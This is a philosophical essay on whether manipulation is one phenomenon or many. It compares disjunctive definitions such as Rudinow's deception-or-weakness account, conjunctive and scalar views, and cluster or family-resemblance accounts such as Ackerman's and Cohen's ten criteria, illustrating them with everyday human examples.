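# Is manipulation one thing or many? Disjunctive, cluster and pluralist accounts

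## What a theory of manipulation has to explain

Manipulation is a way of influencing what a person thinks or does. Philosophers usually hold that it is neither rational persuasion, which offers reasons, nor coercion, which uses force or threats. Shlomo Cohen's *An Elusive Concept* (2025) dates the first English record of the word in this sense to 1828, and philosophers began to publish papers on its meaning only in the 1970s. They still disagree about what manipulation is, and some doubt that it is one thing.

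*The Ethics of Manipulation*, Robert Noggle's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2018, last revised March 2026), illustrates the difficulty with an example. Tonya plans to do one thing and Irving wants her to do another. He has given her his reasons without persuading her, and he is unwilling to use force. He can still charm her until she wants to please him, talk up his option and talk down hers, make her feel guilty about her preference, or nag her. He can make her doubt her own judgement so that she relies on his, a tactic now widely known as gaslighting. Or he can use emotional blackmail, letting her know that he will sulk and withdraw his friendship if she goes ahead.

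Noggle lists ten such tactics, and one could reasonably call any of them manipulation, but they seem to work in quite different ways. Charm works by being pleasant and nagging by being tiresome. Exaggeration works only if Tonya doesn't notice it, whereas she has to notice the threat to sulk for it to work. Cohen's list is longer and includes leading questions, code words, flattery, temptation and ignoring someone until they come looking for you.

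These examples are the data for a theory of manipulation, but our judgments about them could be wrong. If Tonya's plan is seriously immoral, guilt may be what she ought to feel, and perhaps Irving is not manipulating her by making her feel it. A good enough theory might also persuade people to stop counting one of their original examples as manipulation.

### Neither persuasion nor coercion

Cohen traces the usual starting point to a 1978 paper by Joel Rudinow, who observed that most people would distinguish manipulation from persuasion on one side and from coercion on the other. This partly describes Irving, who turns to his tactics after reasons have failed and stops short of force. But it fails as a definition because it states only what manipulation is not.

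Defining manipulation as any influence other than argument or force includes too much. People smile at a clerk to get better service, dress smartly for a job interview, or pat a discouraged colleague on the shoulder. They offer no reasons and use no force, but it would be odd to call them manipulators. Cohen extends the point to tone of voice. "Go on, do as you said" can be an order, a plea or a taunt depending on the delivery, which isn't an argument. The definition would therefore make nearly all speech manipulation.

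The boundary between manipulation and rational persuasion is also disputed. Moti Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, describes a man named James who stands to inherit money from his cousin Jacques. Jacques believes that without God, life would have no meaning and he would have no reason to go on living. James finds the most powerful arguments against God's existence and presents them to Jacques, who reflects on them, accepts them and kills himself. James uses only arguments, yet Gorin counts him as a manipulator. A reader may prefer to call what James did monstrous but not manipulative. But if Gorin is right, some manipulation is carried out by rational persuasion, and half of the usual starting point is false.

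At the other border, with coercion, Cohen considers the sentence "If you don't accept that job offer, I will leave you!" Depending on the couple, it may be a fair reminder of a choice's consequences, pressure, or a threat that amounts to coercion. So a theorist cannot fix the two borders first and then define manipulation as whatever lies between them.

### Trickery and pressure

Most attempts to say what manipulation is take one of two approaches. The first treats it as trickery, which is influence that works by giving the target a faulty belief, emotion, desire or pattern of attention. In the standard example, Shakespeare's Iago leaves a handkerchief where it will make Othello suspicious of his wife, then encourages the suspicion until Othello acts on false beliefs and unjustified jealousy. Trickery is broader than deception as people ordinarily understand it, because the faulty state need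 not be a belief. Someone who keeps a buyer's attention on a trivial detail has tricked him even if the buyer believes nothing false.

The second is pressure, which influences people by making refusal burdensome or unpleasant, short of coercion. For example, a teenager who wants a new phone keeps nagging a parent after each refusal until the parent gives in. The parent knows exactly what the teenager wants and how the nagging is supposed to work, and has no false belief about the phone.

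Cohen points out that theorists model trickery on deception and pressure on coercion, which helps to explain why the two look so different. Among Irving's tactics, exaggeration and gaslighting are trickery, while nagging and the threat to sulk are pressure. Guilt could be either. Irving tricks Tonya if he makes her feel guiltier than she should, but he also pressures her, because guilt is unpleasant and she can end it by giving in. Charm is even harder to place. Noggle doubts that charm offensives involve trickery, and Tonya may not lose much by refusing a charming man.

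Noggle (2020), in *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation*, asks how trickery and pressure can both be forms of the same phenomenon when they seem distinct and each description fits only some of the clear cases. Perhaps they are not, and English uses one word for two things. Or perhaps they share a deeper feature that isn't obvious from the tactics themselves.

### What it is and when it is wrong

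Noggle separates the question of which influences are manipulative (the identification question) from the question of when and why manipulation is wrong (the evaluation question). People tend to confuse the two.

Suppose instead that Irving is an interrogator and Tonya has hidden a bomb in a city. He plays on her guilt and fear until she reveals where it is. This still looks like manipulation, but few people would say that he acted wrongly on balance. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Manipulation* (2025), wants to define manipulation before judging it, because a manipulative act might be good, as when someone manipulates a spouse into avoiding a serious risk to her health.

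Other philosophers suspect that "manipulative" works more like "cruel", so that nobody can call something manipulative without condemning it. A difficulty for this view is that people use the word to explain what is wrong with things. In *Online manipulation*, Jongepier and Klenk (2022) give the example of someone who asks what is morally problematic about social media and is told that it can be manipulative. That answer is informative, but it would be much less so if "manipulative" already meant "influencing people in a bad way".

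These questions are distinct, but an answer to one can constrain the answer to another. A philosopher who defined manipulation as all influence other than persuasion and coercion, and who also held that manipulation is always wrong, would have to condemn the smile at the clerk. Jongepier and Klenk argue more generally that if manipulative acts have no element in common, the same moral reason cannot count against all of them. They suggest that sulking to get one's way is always bad while comforting a friend is fine, although both are arguably manipulative. But tactics with different mechanisms might still be wrong for the same reason, for instance because they damage a person's control over her own choices. Unity could therefore lie in at least two places, the mechanisms of manipulation and what makes it wrong.

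### Definitions and counterexamples

Most philosophers who have tried to answer the identification question have looked for necessary and sufficient conditions. A necessary condition is one that a thing must meet to count, and a sufficient condition is one that is enough by itself. Oxygen is necessary for human life but not sufficient, since people also need water. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* (2003) gives an example of a condition that is both. By the traditional definition, Cockneys are all and only people born within the sound of Bow Bells, the bells of a London church.

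Under a definition of manipulation in this style, an influence is manipulation if and only if it has some feature F. A case of manipulation without F would refute the definition by showing that F is not necessary. For example, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum proposed in 2019 that manipulation is hidden influence, and Noggle replies in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips are manipulative but easy to notice. A case of F without manipulation would also refute the definition, by showing that F is not sufficient. The smile at the clerk is such a case if manipulation is defined as influence that bypasses reason.

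Putting an "or" into the definition does not change these rules. If manipulation is A or B, then either one is enough and neither is necessary, but every case must have at least one of them. A single clear case of manipulation with neither A nor B refutes the definition, and so does a case of A that is not manipulation.

Philosophers call this procedure the method of cases, and Gorin's paper is a good example. He argues against the popular view that manipulation always bypasses or subverts a person's rational capacities. His first case is a politician who is very sceptical about religion but quotes Scripture to win religious voters. The politician depends on their reasoning rather than bypassing it, because they have to infer that he is like them and therefore worth voting for.

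A defender of the view can reply that he subverted their reasoning instead, meaning that he put them into a state, such as panic, in which they could not think properly. Gorin then describes a doctor who does not want to give a ninety-year-old patient an expensive treatment she is demanding. He tells her, truthfully, that 10 percent of patients do not survive it, when he could equally have told her that 90 percent do. She decides against it. The doctor caused no panic and merely exploited a bias she already had. So the defender widens "subvert" again, to cover anything that stops a person's rational capacities from working properly. Gorin then brings in the case of James and Jacques, in which Jacques's capacities worked properly.

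All of this depends on readers agreeing about the cases, and they may not. Jongepier and Klenk ask whose intuitions should count, given that the philosophers who report them come largely from Western, educated and rich societies. Surveys would widen the sample, but it is unclear how much laypeople's judgements can establish about the nature of manipulation. Sunstein asks his readers which of eight cases are manipulative. The cases include a hotel that advertises rooms at $200 a night and leaves out $90 in fees, frightening pictures on cigarette packets, and a city that makes clean energy the default for households. He later asks what people are disagreeing about when they disagree over the meaning of the word. It could be common usage, which a survey might settle, or it could be which way of drawing the line makes best sense of the practice.

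It is also unclear how much a counterexample proves. Cohen grants that social concepts are somewhat vague, so a definition can have some value even if it falls short of strict necessary and sufficient conditions. But he finds problems with so many definitions, and at so many points in each, that he comes to suspect that manipulation has no definition. These repeated failures are some evidence for his suspicion, but not strong evidence, because the next definition might succeed.

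### Wittgenstein on games

The suspicion has respectable precedents in philosophy. Hanoch Ben-Yami's *Vagueness and Family Resemblance* (2015) traces the demand for definitions to Socrates. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates asks what virtue is, and Meno describes the virtue of a man, then that of a woman, and so on. Socrates complains that he asked for one virtue and got a swarm. Most philosophers since then have sided with Socrates, though Ludwig Wittgenstein sided with Meno.

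In sections 66 and 67 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein considers the things we call games. Board games share many features. Card games lack some of these and have others, and ball games differ again. Many games have winners and losers, but a child throwing a ball against a wall has neither, and patience has no competing players. Chess and tennis both take skill, but of very different sorts. Wittgenstein tells his reader not to assume that all games must have something in common, but to "look and see" whether they do. He finds a network of overlapping similarities, which he compares to the similarities of build, features and gait among members of a family. He also compares a concept of this sort to a thread, whose strength comes from many overlapping fibres, none of which has to run its whole length.

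Interpreters disagree about what Wittgenstein meant by family resemblance. Al Zoubi (2016), in *Wittgenstein and Family Concepts*, distinguishes three readings. On the first, the similarities themselves explain why we use one word for all the cases. On the second, which is historical, the word spread from old cases to new ones. On the third, which is mixed, similarity is only one of several relevant relations. The historical reading has some appeal for "manipulation", which comes from the Latin for "hand" and still refers to the handling of bones and machinery.

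Wittgenstein also anticipates the reply that games do have something in common, namely the disjunction of all their common properties, and dismisses it as playing with words. This looks like a problem for anyone who wants to define manipulation with an "or", but how serious it is depends on the list of alternatives. The definition explains nothing if a theorist adds an alternative whenever a new case turns up, whereas a new case can at least show that a short list fixed in advance is wrong.

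Ben-Yami distinguishes family resemblance from vagueness. "Red" is vague, because some shades hover between red and orange, but it is not a family resemblance concept, because there are not several different criteria for being red. Borderline cases of manipulation therefore do not show that manipulation lacks a common feature, since that feature might come in degrees. Ben-Yami also concedes that failing to find something common to all games does not prove that there is nothing to find. Another problem is that resemblance alone would make concepts too broad. War resembles games in having winners, losers and strategies, but it is not a game. Ben-Yami answers that we learn "game" and "war" as contrasting words, and each helps to limit the other. "Persuasion" and "coercion" might help to limit "manipulation" in the same way, although the borders between them are blurred.

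Philosophers have given four main answers to Noggle's puzzle. On a unified account, all manipulation shares one feature that makes it manipulation. On Noggle's own Mistake Account, that feature is influencing people by inducing a mistake. A disjunctive account defines manipulation as A or B or C, any one of which is enough. Rudinow, for example, proposed deception or playing on a supposed weakness. Cohen and others defend a cluster account, on which many criteria count towards manipulation but none is necessary, and cases resemble one another in overlapping ways. Pluralists think that the word covers several mechanisms or wrongs, and that we should explain and judge each separately.

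## Disjunctive definitions: deception, pressure or playing on weakness

Joel Rudinow's 1978 paper contains one of the earliest philosophical definitions of manipulation, and the definition is disjunctive. His examples help explain why. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, quotes one about a man named Smith, who turns up at a psychiatric clinic after another terrible fight with his wife. Smith says that unless the clinic admits him, he will get drunk, brawl and end up in the emergency ward or in jail. The admitting officer refuses because the clinic is overburdened. Smith replies that he will climb the water tower and make such a scene that the officer will have to admit him. Half an hour later he returns with some policemen, who report that they talked him down from the tower and suggest keeping him overnight. The clinic admits him.

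Rudinow thinks it obvious that Smith manipulates both the policemen and the officer, but Smith does so in different ways. The policemen falsely believe that Smith is a suicide risk. The officer need not believe anything false, since Smith told him the plan in advance. He gives in because he can hardly turn away a man the police have just brought down from a water tower.

In another of Rudinow's examples, Jones is about to leave for his weekly poker game when his wife starts seducing him. He accuses her of trying to manipulate him into staying at home, and she admits it at once. She doesn't deceive or threaten him.

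### Rudinow's two formulas

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives both versions of Rudinow's definition. On the first, A attempts to manipulate S if and only if A attempts to influence S's behaviour by deception, by pressure, or by playing on a supposed weakness of S. This defines the attempt, so the tactic doesn't have to work. The weakness is only "supposed", so A just has to believe that S has it. If Jones's wife is wrong about how easily she can tempt him, she has still tried to manipulate him.

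Rudinow then narrows the part about pressure. People often pressure each other openly, as when a union announces the date of a strike or a buyer says he will go to another dealer unless the price comes down, and it would be odd to call all of this manipulation. Rudinow therefore counts pressure as manipulative only if the manipulator directs it at some supposed weakness that will leave the target unable to resist. He then no longer needs to list pressure separately, because pressure aimed at a weakness is already a way of playing on a weakness, and other pressure is not manipulation. His final definition requires either deception or playing on a supposed weakness.

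Suppose that Irving exaggerates the advantages of the option he wants Tonya to choose. He is trying to give her a false belief. This is deception, which is enough to count as attempted manipulation whether or not he also plays on a weakness. Now suppose that he truthfully tells her he will sulk and withdraw his friendship if she refuses. If he chose this threat because he thinks she can't bear anyone being angry with her, he is attempting to manipulate her. If he is only telling her the consequences of refusing and expects her to weigh them, he is pressuring her but not manipulating her.

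The final definition also covers tactics that involve no pressure. Charm counts if Irving uses it because he thinks Tonya is easily swayed by attention. Cohen takes another example from psychological research. People at a photocopier are more willing to let someone go ahead of them if he gives a reason, and an empty reason ("because I have to make some copies") works as well as a real one. Someone who gives the empty reason tells the truth and threatens nobody, but he exploits people's readiness to accept anything that sounds like a reason.

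"Unable to resist" is too strong if taken literally. A parent who gives in to nagging could usually have held out, and Jones could have gone to his poker game. Cohen also notes that some theorists think manipulation becomes coercion when pressure becomes irresistible, so on their view Rudinow's manipulative pressure, read literally, would be coercion. He would do better to say that the weakness makes resistance much harder, though that leaves open how much harder it has to be.

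The admitting officer is a more awkward case because it isn't clear what his weakness is. He need not be timid or vain, and a sensible officer in his position would probably do the same. If being in a weak position counts as a weakness, then the word covers people's circumstances as well as their characters, and anyone with only one good option has a weakness. Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, read Rudinow as describing cases in which one person manoeuvres another into a situation with very limited options. This fits the officer much better than it fits the policemen.

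### Marketing and medical research

Tomlinson took up the disjunctive approach in 1986, and later writers adapted it to particular fields. *A Framework for Assessing Immorally Manipulative Marketing Tactics* (Sher 2011) sets out criteria for marketers to apply to their own work. On Sher's account, a tactic is manipulative if the marketer intends it to motivate people by undermining what the marketer believes is their normal decision-making process. The marketer can do this by deceiving them or by playing on a vulnerability he believes that process has. Such a tactic is morally impermissible unless there are strong enough "redemptive" considerations.

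Sher's definition, like Rudinow's, depends heavily on what the influencer believes. But Sher requires a vulnerability in how people decide, while Rudinow required only a weakness. Sher also treats deception and playing on a vulnerability as two ways of undermining a decision, whereas Rudinow listed them without saying what they have in common.

Mandava and Millum (2013), in *Manipulation in the Enrollment of Research Participants*, start with a doctor struggling to recruit patients for a trial of a blood-pressure drug. A colleague advises him to have the patients shown into his office, make them wait, and sit behind his desk in a white coat and stethoscope. "These people don't like to say no to doctors," the colleague explains. The doctor would not be lying to the patients or threatening them, so Mandava and Millum think that if the plan is wrong, it is wrong because it is manipulative.

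They say that their account builds on Rudinow's, but they divide playing on a weakness into two kinds, which gives them three kinds of manipulation in all:

- Deceptive manipulation is deceiving someone about facts that bear on the decision. Bill knows that his bike is in poor condition, tells Anne that it is in perfect shape, and sells it to her for a hundred dollars.
- Motivational manipulation is getting someone to act on a desire that she would reject, on reflection, as a reason for acting. A Hare Krishna member hands a passer-by a flower as a gift and then asks for a donation. She has no interest in supporting the group, but with the flower in her hand she feels bad about walking on, so she pays.
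- Circumstantial manipulation is illegitimately changing someone's options so that what the manipulator wants becomes the most reasonable thing to do. Peter invites John to an expensive restaurant and then announces that he has "forgotten" his wallet. John understands the situation perfectly well by then, and he pays because he stands by his friends and doesn't want a fuss.

Peter deceives John about the wallet before the dinner, but John knows everything relevant by the time he has to decide about the bill. This makes better sense of Smith and the admitting officer than Rudinow's own definition does. Smith deceived the policemen to corner the officer, and we can say so without finding a weakness in the officer.

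The drawback is that much now depends on the word "illegitimately". Mandava and Millum imagine wanting a donation from Sebastian, who would refuse in private but will give something if his colleagues are watching. On their view, asking him in the break room when he happens to be there is fine, but luring him there with a false promise of free cake and then asking him is manipulation. Sebastian faces the same choice in front of the same colleagues either way, and the difference is whether someone wronged him to get him there. So applying this part of the definition requires already having a view about which ways of arranging a situation are wrong.

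Mandava and Millum accept this. Their definition is deliberately moralised, meant to pick out the ways of motivating people that disrespect their autonomy without coercing them. They doubt that the everyday word "manipulation" refers to a single concept.

Their three kinds also have different consequences. Only deceptive manipulation makes consent invalid, because the person doesn't know what she is agreeing to. The passer-by with the flower knew what she was paying for and could have walked away, so she can't legitimately demand her money back. Motivational and circumstantial manipulation are still wrong, but good enough results can outweigh the wrong if there is no better way of getting them. Mandava and Millum's example is the Australian law that put cigarettes in olive-green packets because young people found the colour unappealing. The colour of a packet is no reason to smoke or not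 to smoke, so they count the law as motivational manipulation, but they think it may well be justified. They don't think the white coat is justified, since the trial is probably not important enough to justify manipulating patients and could probably recruit them without manipulation.

### Options, information and psychology

Mandava and Millum narrowed an older, much broader account. In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King treat manipulation as a catch-all category for any intentional and successful influence that either changes the choices actually available to a person without coercing her, or changes her perception of those choices without persuading her by reasons. They divide it into manipulation of options, of information and of psychology.

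In *Between Reason and Coercion*, Blumenthal-Barby (2012) collects examples from what she calls the predominant classification of manipulation in bioethics, which has three categories. A person can manipulate someone's options by adding or removing some, offering incentives, or threatening punishments that the other person could resist. Manipulating information includes lying, withholding facts, slanting them and exaggerating. Psychological manipulation includes flattery, guilt, subliminal suggestion and appeals to emotional weakness.

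These headings are useful for sorting tactics, but they cover too much. Blumenthal-Barby points out that a professor who offers extra credit for attending a lecture has changed her students' options, so by this definition she has manipulated them. So has a husband who flatters his wife to cheer her up after a hard day. Few people would call either manipulation. Mandava and Millum make a similar complaint about ordinary offers. If Mudit offers Frank twenty dollars to wash his car, Frank has one more option and Mudit has treated him with respect.

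Faden, Beauchamp and King can reply that they don't condemn everything they classify as manipulation. They ask how hard the influence is to resist and how far it interferes with the person's understanding, and they hold that some manipulation leaves autonomy intact. These two tests correspond roughly to pressure and trickery, so their evaluation of manipulation is disjunctive too. Blumenthal-Barby objects that resistibility is the wrong thing to measure when the person doesn't know that anyone is influencing her. She also thinks that requiring substantial understanding is too strict, because it would count every decision made on inadequate information as lacking autonomy.

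A narrow definition has the opposite problem. Legislators sometimes attach an amendment to a bill to make it so unappealing that its own supporters vote it down. Noggle lists this among the things people call political manipulation, and says it seems to remain manipulation even when done openly. The bill's supporters have not been deceived, and they vote sensibly given what the bill has become. Rudinow can count the amendment as manipulation only by saying its targets have a weakness, and Mandava and Millum only by calling it illegitimate, although it may be within the rules. Faden, Beauchamp and King's definition covers the amendment because it changes people's options, but the same clause also makes the professor a manipulator.

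### Mixtures of coercion, deception and persuasion

A definition can also join trickery and pressure with "and" instead of "or". Patricia Greenspan suggested in 2003 that manipulation has "a foot in both" coercion and deception without fitting squarely into either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests reading this as a conjunctive theory, on which manipulation combines elements of pressure and deception. Many real cases involve both, as when adolescents press a friend to smoke and exaggerate how much everyone will despise him if he refuses.

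But they could instead tell him the truth about what everyone will think, which would be peer pressure without deception. Misdirection can also work without pressure. If both are manipulation, as they seem to be, then manipulation does not require both deception and pressure, and the conjunctive theory is false. Greenspan's remark may still describe many typical cases. A disjunctive definition covers these cases, because "deception or playing on a weakness" allows either one alone or both at once.

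Sapir Handelman's 2009 book on manipulation suggests a different approach, which uses two scales. A scale of pressure would run from rational persuasion to coercion, and a scale of deceptiveness from rational persuasion to outright lying. Manipulation would occupy a region between rational persuasion, coercion and lying. Handelman adds a further dimension for how much control the influence exerts. This sort of account can handle pure cases, since an influence can involve no deception and still fall in that region. It also allows for degrees, which Rudinow's definition does not.

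One difficulty is that the scales may not measure the right things. In an example of Cohen's, a gang member stops you in an alley and threatens to beat you up unless you hand over your shoes. In another version, a frivolous rich man who likes toying with people offers you a million dollars for your shoes. You might well find the offer harder to resist than the threat. But the threat is coercion and the offer is manipulation at most, so the amount of pressure doesn't determine whether an act is coercion or manipulation.

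Handelman describes manipulation as a "weird mixture" of persuasion, coercion and deception. Cohen replies that this leaves open whether every case contains all three, which combinations fail to produce manipulation, and why the ones that succeed are all instances of the same thing. It is also hard to see how persuasion, which gives people information, can blend with deception, which conceals it.

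A single conversation can mix true information with deception. An estate agent can give a buyer accurate figures about the roof and lie about the damp, and both will affect what the buyer decides. But this doesn't tell us how much of each makes manipulation, and without a rule for that, the boundaries of manipulation are undefined. Cohen himself gives up looking for a formula and defends a cluster account, which one could write out as a disjunction only by listing every combination of features that counts as manipulation.

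### What the "or" achieves

The main argument for a disjunctive definition is that it covers more cases. Defining manipulation as trickery leaves out nagging and emotional blackmail, while defining it as pressure leaves out Iago's deceptions. Rudinow's definition covers all of these in two short clauses.

A disjunctive definition also gives an investigator specific things to look for. Someone looking into a sales campaign can ask whether the company tried to make customers believe anything false, and whether it chose a tactic because of a weakness it thought they had. People often leave evidence about both. In Mandava and Millum's story, the colleague remarks that these patients don't like to say no to doctors, which is the sort of thing an investigator would hope to find in an email. Checking whether the company bypassed its customers' rational agency is much harder. The prohibitions in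 the EU's AI Act are also a list of alternatives.

A disjunctive definition fails, however, if any one of its parts covers cases that aren't manipulation, and Cohen has a counterexample to the part about deception. A man wakes up too grumpy for even the smallest conversation. A passer-by asks him whether this street leads to the market. He knows the answer, but a true answer might lead to another question, so he says "No clue!" and the passer-by walks on. The man lied to stop the passer-by from talking to him, so on Rudinow's definition he was attempting manipulation. Cohen thinks he wasn't, because a manipulator has to take some interest in how the other person's mind works, and this man wanted nothing to do with the passer-by. Handelman similarly thinks that a liar who simply misleads someone lacks the sophistication of a manipulator.

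Rudinow's defenders could insist that this is a trivial case of manipulation. Alternatively, they could adopt Sher's condition and say that the lie did not undermine the passer-by's decision-making, which worked normally on false information. But Anne's decision-making also worked normally when she bought the broken bike. If that means the grumpy man did not manipulate the passer-by, then Bill did not manipulate Anne, and the definition should count him as a manipulator. I find the first reply more natural, though it means calling something manipulation that few people would.

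### Whether "weakness" is the common feature

Rudinow dropped pressure from his list because manipulative pressure already plays on a weakness. One could try to drop deception for the same reason. Liars rely on people's tendency to believe what they are told, and if that tendency is a weakness, every liar plays on a weakness. The definition would then shrink to "playing on a supposed weakness", which is a unified account.

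But trust is often not a weakness. Anne asked Bill a sensible question and acted sensibly on his answer, and Mandava and Millum note that deception relies partly on the target's rationality. If we stretch "weakness" to mean anything about a person that someone else can use to move him, then rational persuasion plays on weaknesses too. In another of their examples, Elizabeth gets Miguel to join her on a ten-mile run by reminding him that his marathon is only a month away. She uses his ambition to move him without manipulating him.

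The word "weakness" is hard to apply even where nobody lies. Mandava and Millum discuss a malaria trial in which medical students went from house to house asking people to take part. People agreed before the students had finished explaining the project, because their culture required them to welcome visitors and not disappoint them. If the students had noticed this and carried on, perhaps delaying their explanation until they were indoors, Mandava and Millum would call it circumstantial manipulation. Yet the villagers might well endorse their custom on reflection, and hospitality is an odd thing to call a weakness. It gave the students a way to influence them, but so does any motive that another person knows about.

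The definition needs a way to tell which forms of leverage over others a person may use. Sher answers that manipulators undermine normal decision-making, and Mandava and Millum answer that they disrespect autonomy. On both accounts, the alternatives joined by "or" are different ways of having one shared feature. Rudinow's definition names no such feature unless "weakness" counts as one, so it is open to Noggle's demand for an explanation of why deception and pressure belong together.

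## Manipulation as a cluster or family-resemblance concept

Rudinow held that deception is enough to make an influence manipulative. Felicia Ackerman, in *The Concept of Manipulativeness* (1995), denied that any single feature is enough. On her view, many features count towards manipulation, and an influence can be manipulative by having only some of them. If she is right, deception and pressure can both be forms of manipulation without sharing a feature that makes them manipulative.

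According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Felicia Ackerman's list of the features of manipulativeness includes inhibiting rational deliberation, unethicalness, deceptiveness, playing on non-rational impulses, shrewdness and pressure. She says that the word "manipulative" has "combinatorial vagueness", meaning that it is vague about which combinations of these features are enough, rather than about shades, as "red" is.

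Ackerman claims that none of the features is necessary or sufficient for manipulation, and ordinary examples support her. The features can be present without manipulation. Someone who lies about his age to a website is deceptive, a union that announces a strike uses pressure, a burglar acts unethically, and a chess player can be shrewd, all without manipulating anyone. Loud music inhibits deliberation and comedians play on non-rational impulses, usually without manipulating anyone either. Manipulation can also occur without the features. A nagging teenager manipulates without deceiving, and a flatterer can manipulate without using pressure. An interrogator who plays on a bomber's guilt may be doing the right thing, and a toddler who screams until she gets a biscuit isn't shrewd, though her parents may well feel manipulated. If Gorin is right about James, who argued his cousin Jacques out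 of his faith and so into suicide, manipulation doesn't require inhibiting deliberation or playing on non-rational impulses.

### Cohen's ten criteria

Thirty years later, Shlomo Cohen developed this approach into a full theory that treats manipulation as a cluster concept with ten criteria, none of them necessary. Everyday cases, some from the opening chapter of his book, can illustrate each criterion.

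1. The kind of intention. A shop assistant smiles at customers because a manual told her that smiling sells shoes. She means to work on them, not to convince them.
2. The intensity of the intention. One man mentions that he'd like a lift to the airport. Another steers every conversation for a week towards the price of taxis.
3. Getting into the target's head. An employee wants his boss to be furious with Yvonne. He knows she will suspect Yvonne as soon as she hears about a blunder, so he describes the blunder first and only later mentions that Zack was responsible. By then she is too angry to calm down completely.
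4. Exploiting psychological vulnerability. A man knows that a colleague will do almost anything for people who praise her. He needs her help, so he praises everything she does that he sincerely likes.
5. Bypassing or subverting rational control. Someone whispers messages to a person who is falling asleep.
6. Non-transparency. A manufacturer adds an inert white pigment to toothpaste so that people will unconsciously expect it to whiten their teeth.
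7. The effect on the target. A woman gives up a holiday she was looking forward to because her mother has made her feel guilty about it.
8. Acting for the influencer's own sake. A waiter flirts with diners to get bigger tips.
9. Making the target a pawn in a grand plan. Daphne leads Gabby through a series of small, sensible choices to the one that Daphne wanted all along.
10. A low baseline expectation of influence. Car buyers expect sales talk from the dealer, but not from the stranger admiring the same car, who turns out to work for the dealer.

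Ackerman's list includes unethicalness, but Cohen's does not. Cohen wants a purely descriptive concept, and he also argues that manipulation is not even typically bad.

The more criteria an influence meets, the closer it is to a prototype of manipulation. Many of the criteria also come in degrees. The result is a continuum from clear cases of manipulation to clear cases of something else, with no sharp boundary. Cohen therefore doesn't expect readers to accept all his examples. He hopes they will agree about the great majority and see why someone else might plausibly call the rest manipulation.

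The theory gives sensible results for some awkward cases. James fails two criteria, because he used only good arguments and so did not bypass Jacques's rational control, and because people expect arguments about religion to influence them. But he meets the other eight on a natural reading, including exploiting a vulnerability and hiding his purpose. The grumpy man who said "No clue!" to a passer-by meets three criteria, since he was not transparent, acted for his own sake and may have sent the passer-by the wrong way. This low count explains why calling him a manipulator seems odd.

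Nagging is a harder case for Cohen's theory. A teenager who nags a parent for a phone is determined, acts for his own sake and gets the parent to do something unwelcome. Perhaps he also exploits the parent's tiredness and wears down the parent's judgement. But he is completely open about it, has no grand plan, and behaves as parents expect teenagers to behave. Nagging therefore looks like a marginal case on Cohen's theory, whereas pressure theorists treat it as a paradigm. Cohen could say that they chose the wrong paradigm, but he would need a reason to start from different ones.

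### Seeing an influence as manipulation

In *Manipulation as Conceptual Metaphor*, Cohen (2025) gives no formula for which combinations of the ten criteria count as manipulation. He thinks that we perceive which ones do. He starts from the observation that rational persuasion and other kinds of influence are often two aspects of the same act. When a friend recommends a film, for example, her enthusiasm is not an argument, but it is some evidence that the film is good. Suppose she exaggerates her enthusiasm a little, waits until you are tired, and mentions how disappointed she would be to go alone. At some point you start to see her as manipulating you, though no single change made the difference.

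An example Cohen uses against Gorin's definition supports the same point. David wants to meet a friend of Dina's. When Dina asks him whether she should go to a party, he tells her truthfully that she would make useful professional contacts there, hoping that she will bring her friend. Cohen sees no manipulation in this, because Dina asked for advice and got good advice. In a second version, Dina is attracted to David and he knows it. He approaches her and gives her the same reason for going, with the same hope. Cohen thinks that this time David manipulates her. Gorin's definition refers to motives and reasons but not to who started the conversation, and Cohen argues that we need a prior feel for manipulation to know that who started it matters.

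One difficulty is whose perception counts. The target of a well-hidden manipulation doesn't perceive it, so Cohen must mean what an informed observer would perceive. But informed observers often disagree. A politician's supporters may find a speech moving while his opponents find it manipulative, even if both know how his staff wrote it. Cohen can accept disagreement about borderline cases, since his theory predicts it, but disagreement is more of a problem if each side thinks the case is clear.

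Manipulation could also have a definition even if we recognise it by perception. Native speakers can hear that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to state the rule it breaks, and grammarians sometimes find the rule later. Perhaps people who see manipulation in David's second conversation are responding to a common feature that no philosopher has stated correctly. Cohen needs, and makes, the stronger claim that perception constitutes the concept and doesn't merely detect something already there. He argues for this on the grounds that the relevant factors are numerous and interact in countless ways, but that only makes a simple rule unlikely, not impossible.

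### The machine metaphor

Cohen says that we perceive "mechanification", meaning that we see one person influencing another as if operating a machine. He calls manipulation a conceptual metaphor, a way of understanding one thing in terms of another, as when people think of time as money and talk of spending an hour. People often use this metaphor when they say that manipulators press people's buttons and pull their strings. The other meaning of "manipulation", handling objects and machinery, fits the metaphor too.

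The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Cohen as calling the metaphor of operating a machine "constitutive of the concept of manipulation", meaning that it is part of what makes the concept what it is. Cohen's *Manipulation and Respect for Persons* (2025) goes further and calls treating others as if they were machines the essence of manipulation. This sounds like a unified account. One could say that an influence is manipulation if and only if the machine metaphor is apt for it, which would give Iago and the nagging teenager something in common.

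Cohen can reply that whether the metaphor is apt depends on the criteria, which different cases meet in different combinations, so aptness is not a separate feature that an investigator could look for. A loud bang, a sudden silence and a letter from the tax office can all alarm people, and it would be a mistake to look for some further property they share. On this reading, manipulative acts are alike in how informed people see them, while Noggle looks for a similarity in what the acts do to the target.

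If Cohen can say what makes the metaphor apt without going through the list, he has found a common feature and hardly needs the cluster. Otherwise, the metaphor adds little to the list. The account is also somewhat circular, because its first criterion concerns the intention to influence someone in a mechanifying way. We would have to understand mechanification to apply a criterion that helps determine whether something is mechanification. The circle may be harmless if we can describe the intention in other terms, for example as wanting a reaction from someone whether or not it makes sense to her.

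Mechanification also doesn't seem sufficient on its own. When a drill sergeant shouts an order and forty recruits turn left without thinking, they resemble a machine, but the sergeant isn't manipulating them. Cohen could reply that the recruits know what he is doing and expect it, but transparency and expectation don't make them any less like a machine. So either the metaphor has to be combined with the criteria, or Cohen means a narrower kind of machine-operating than the phrase suggests.

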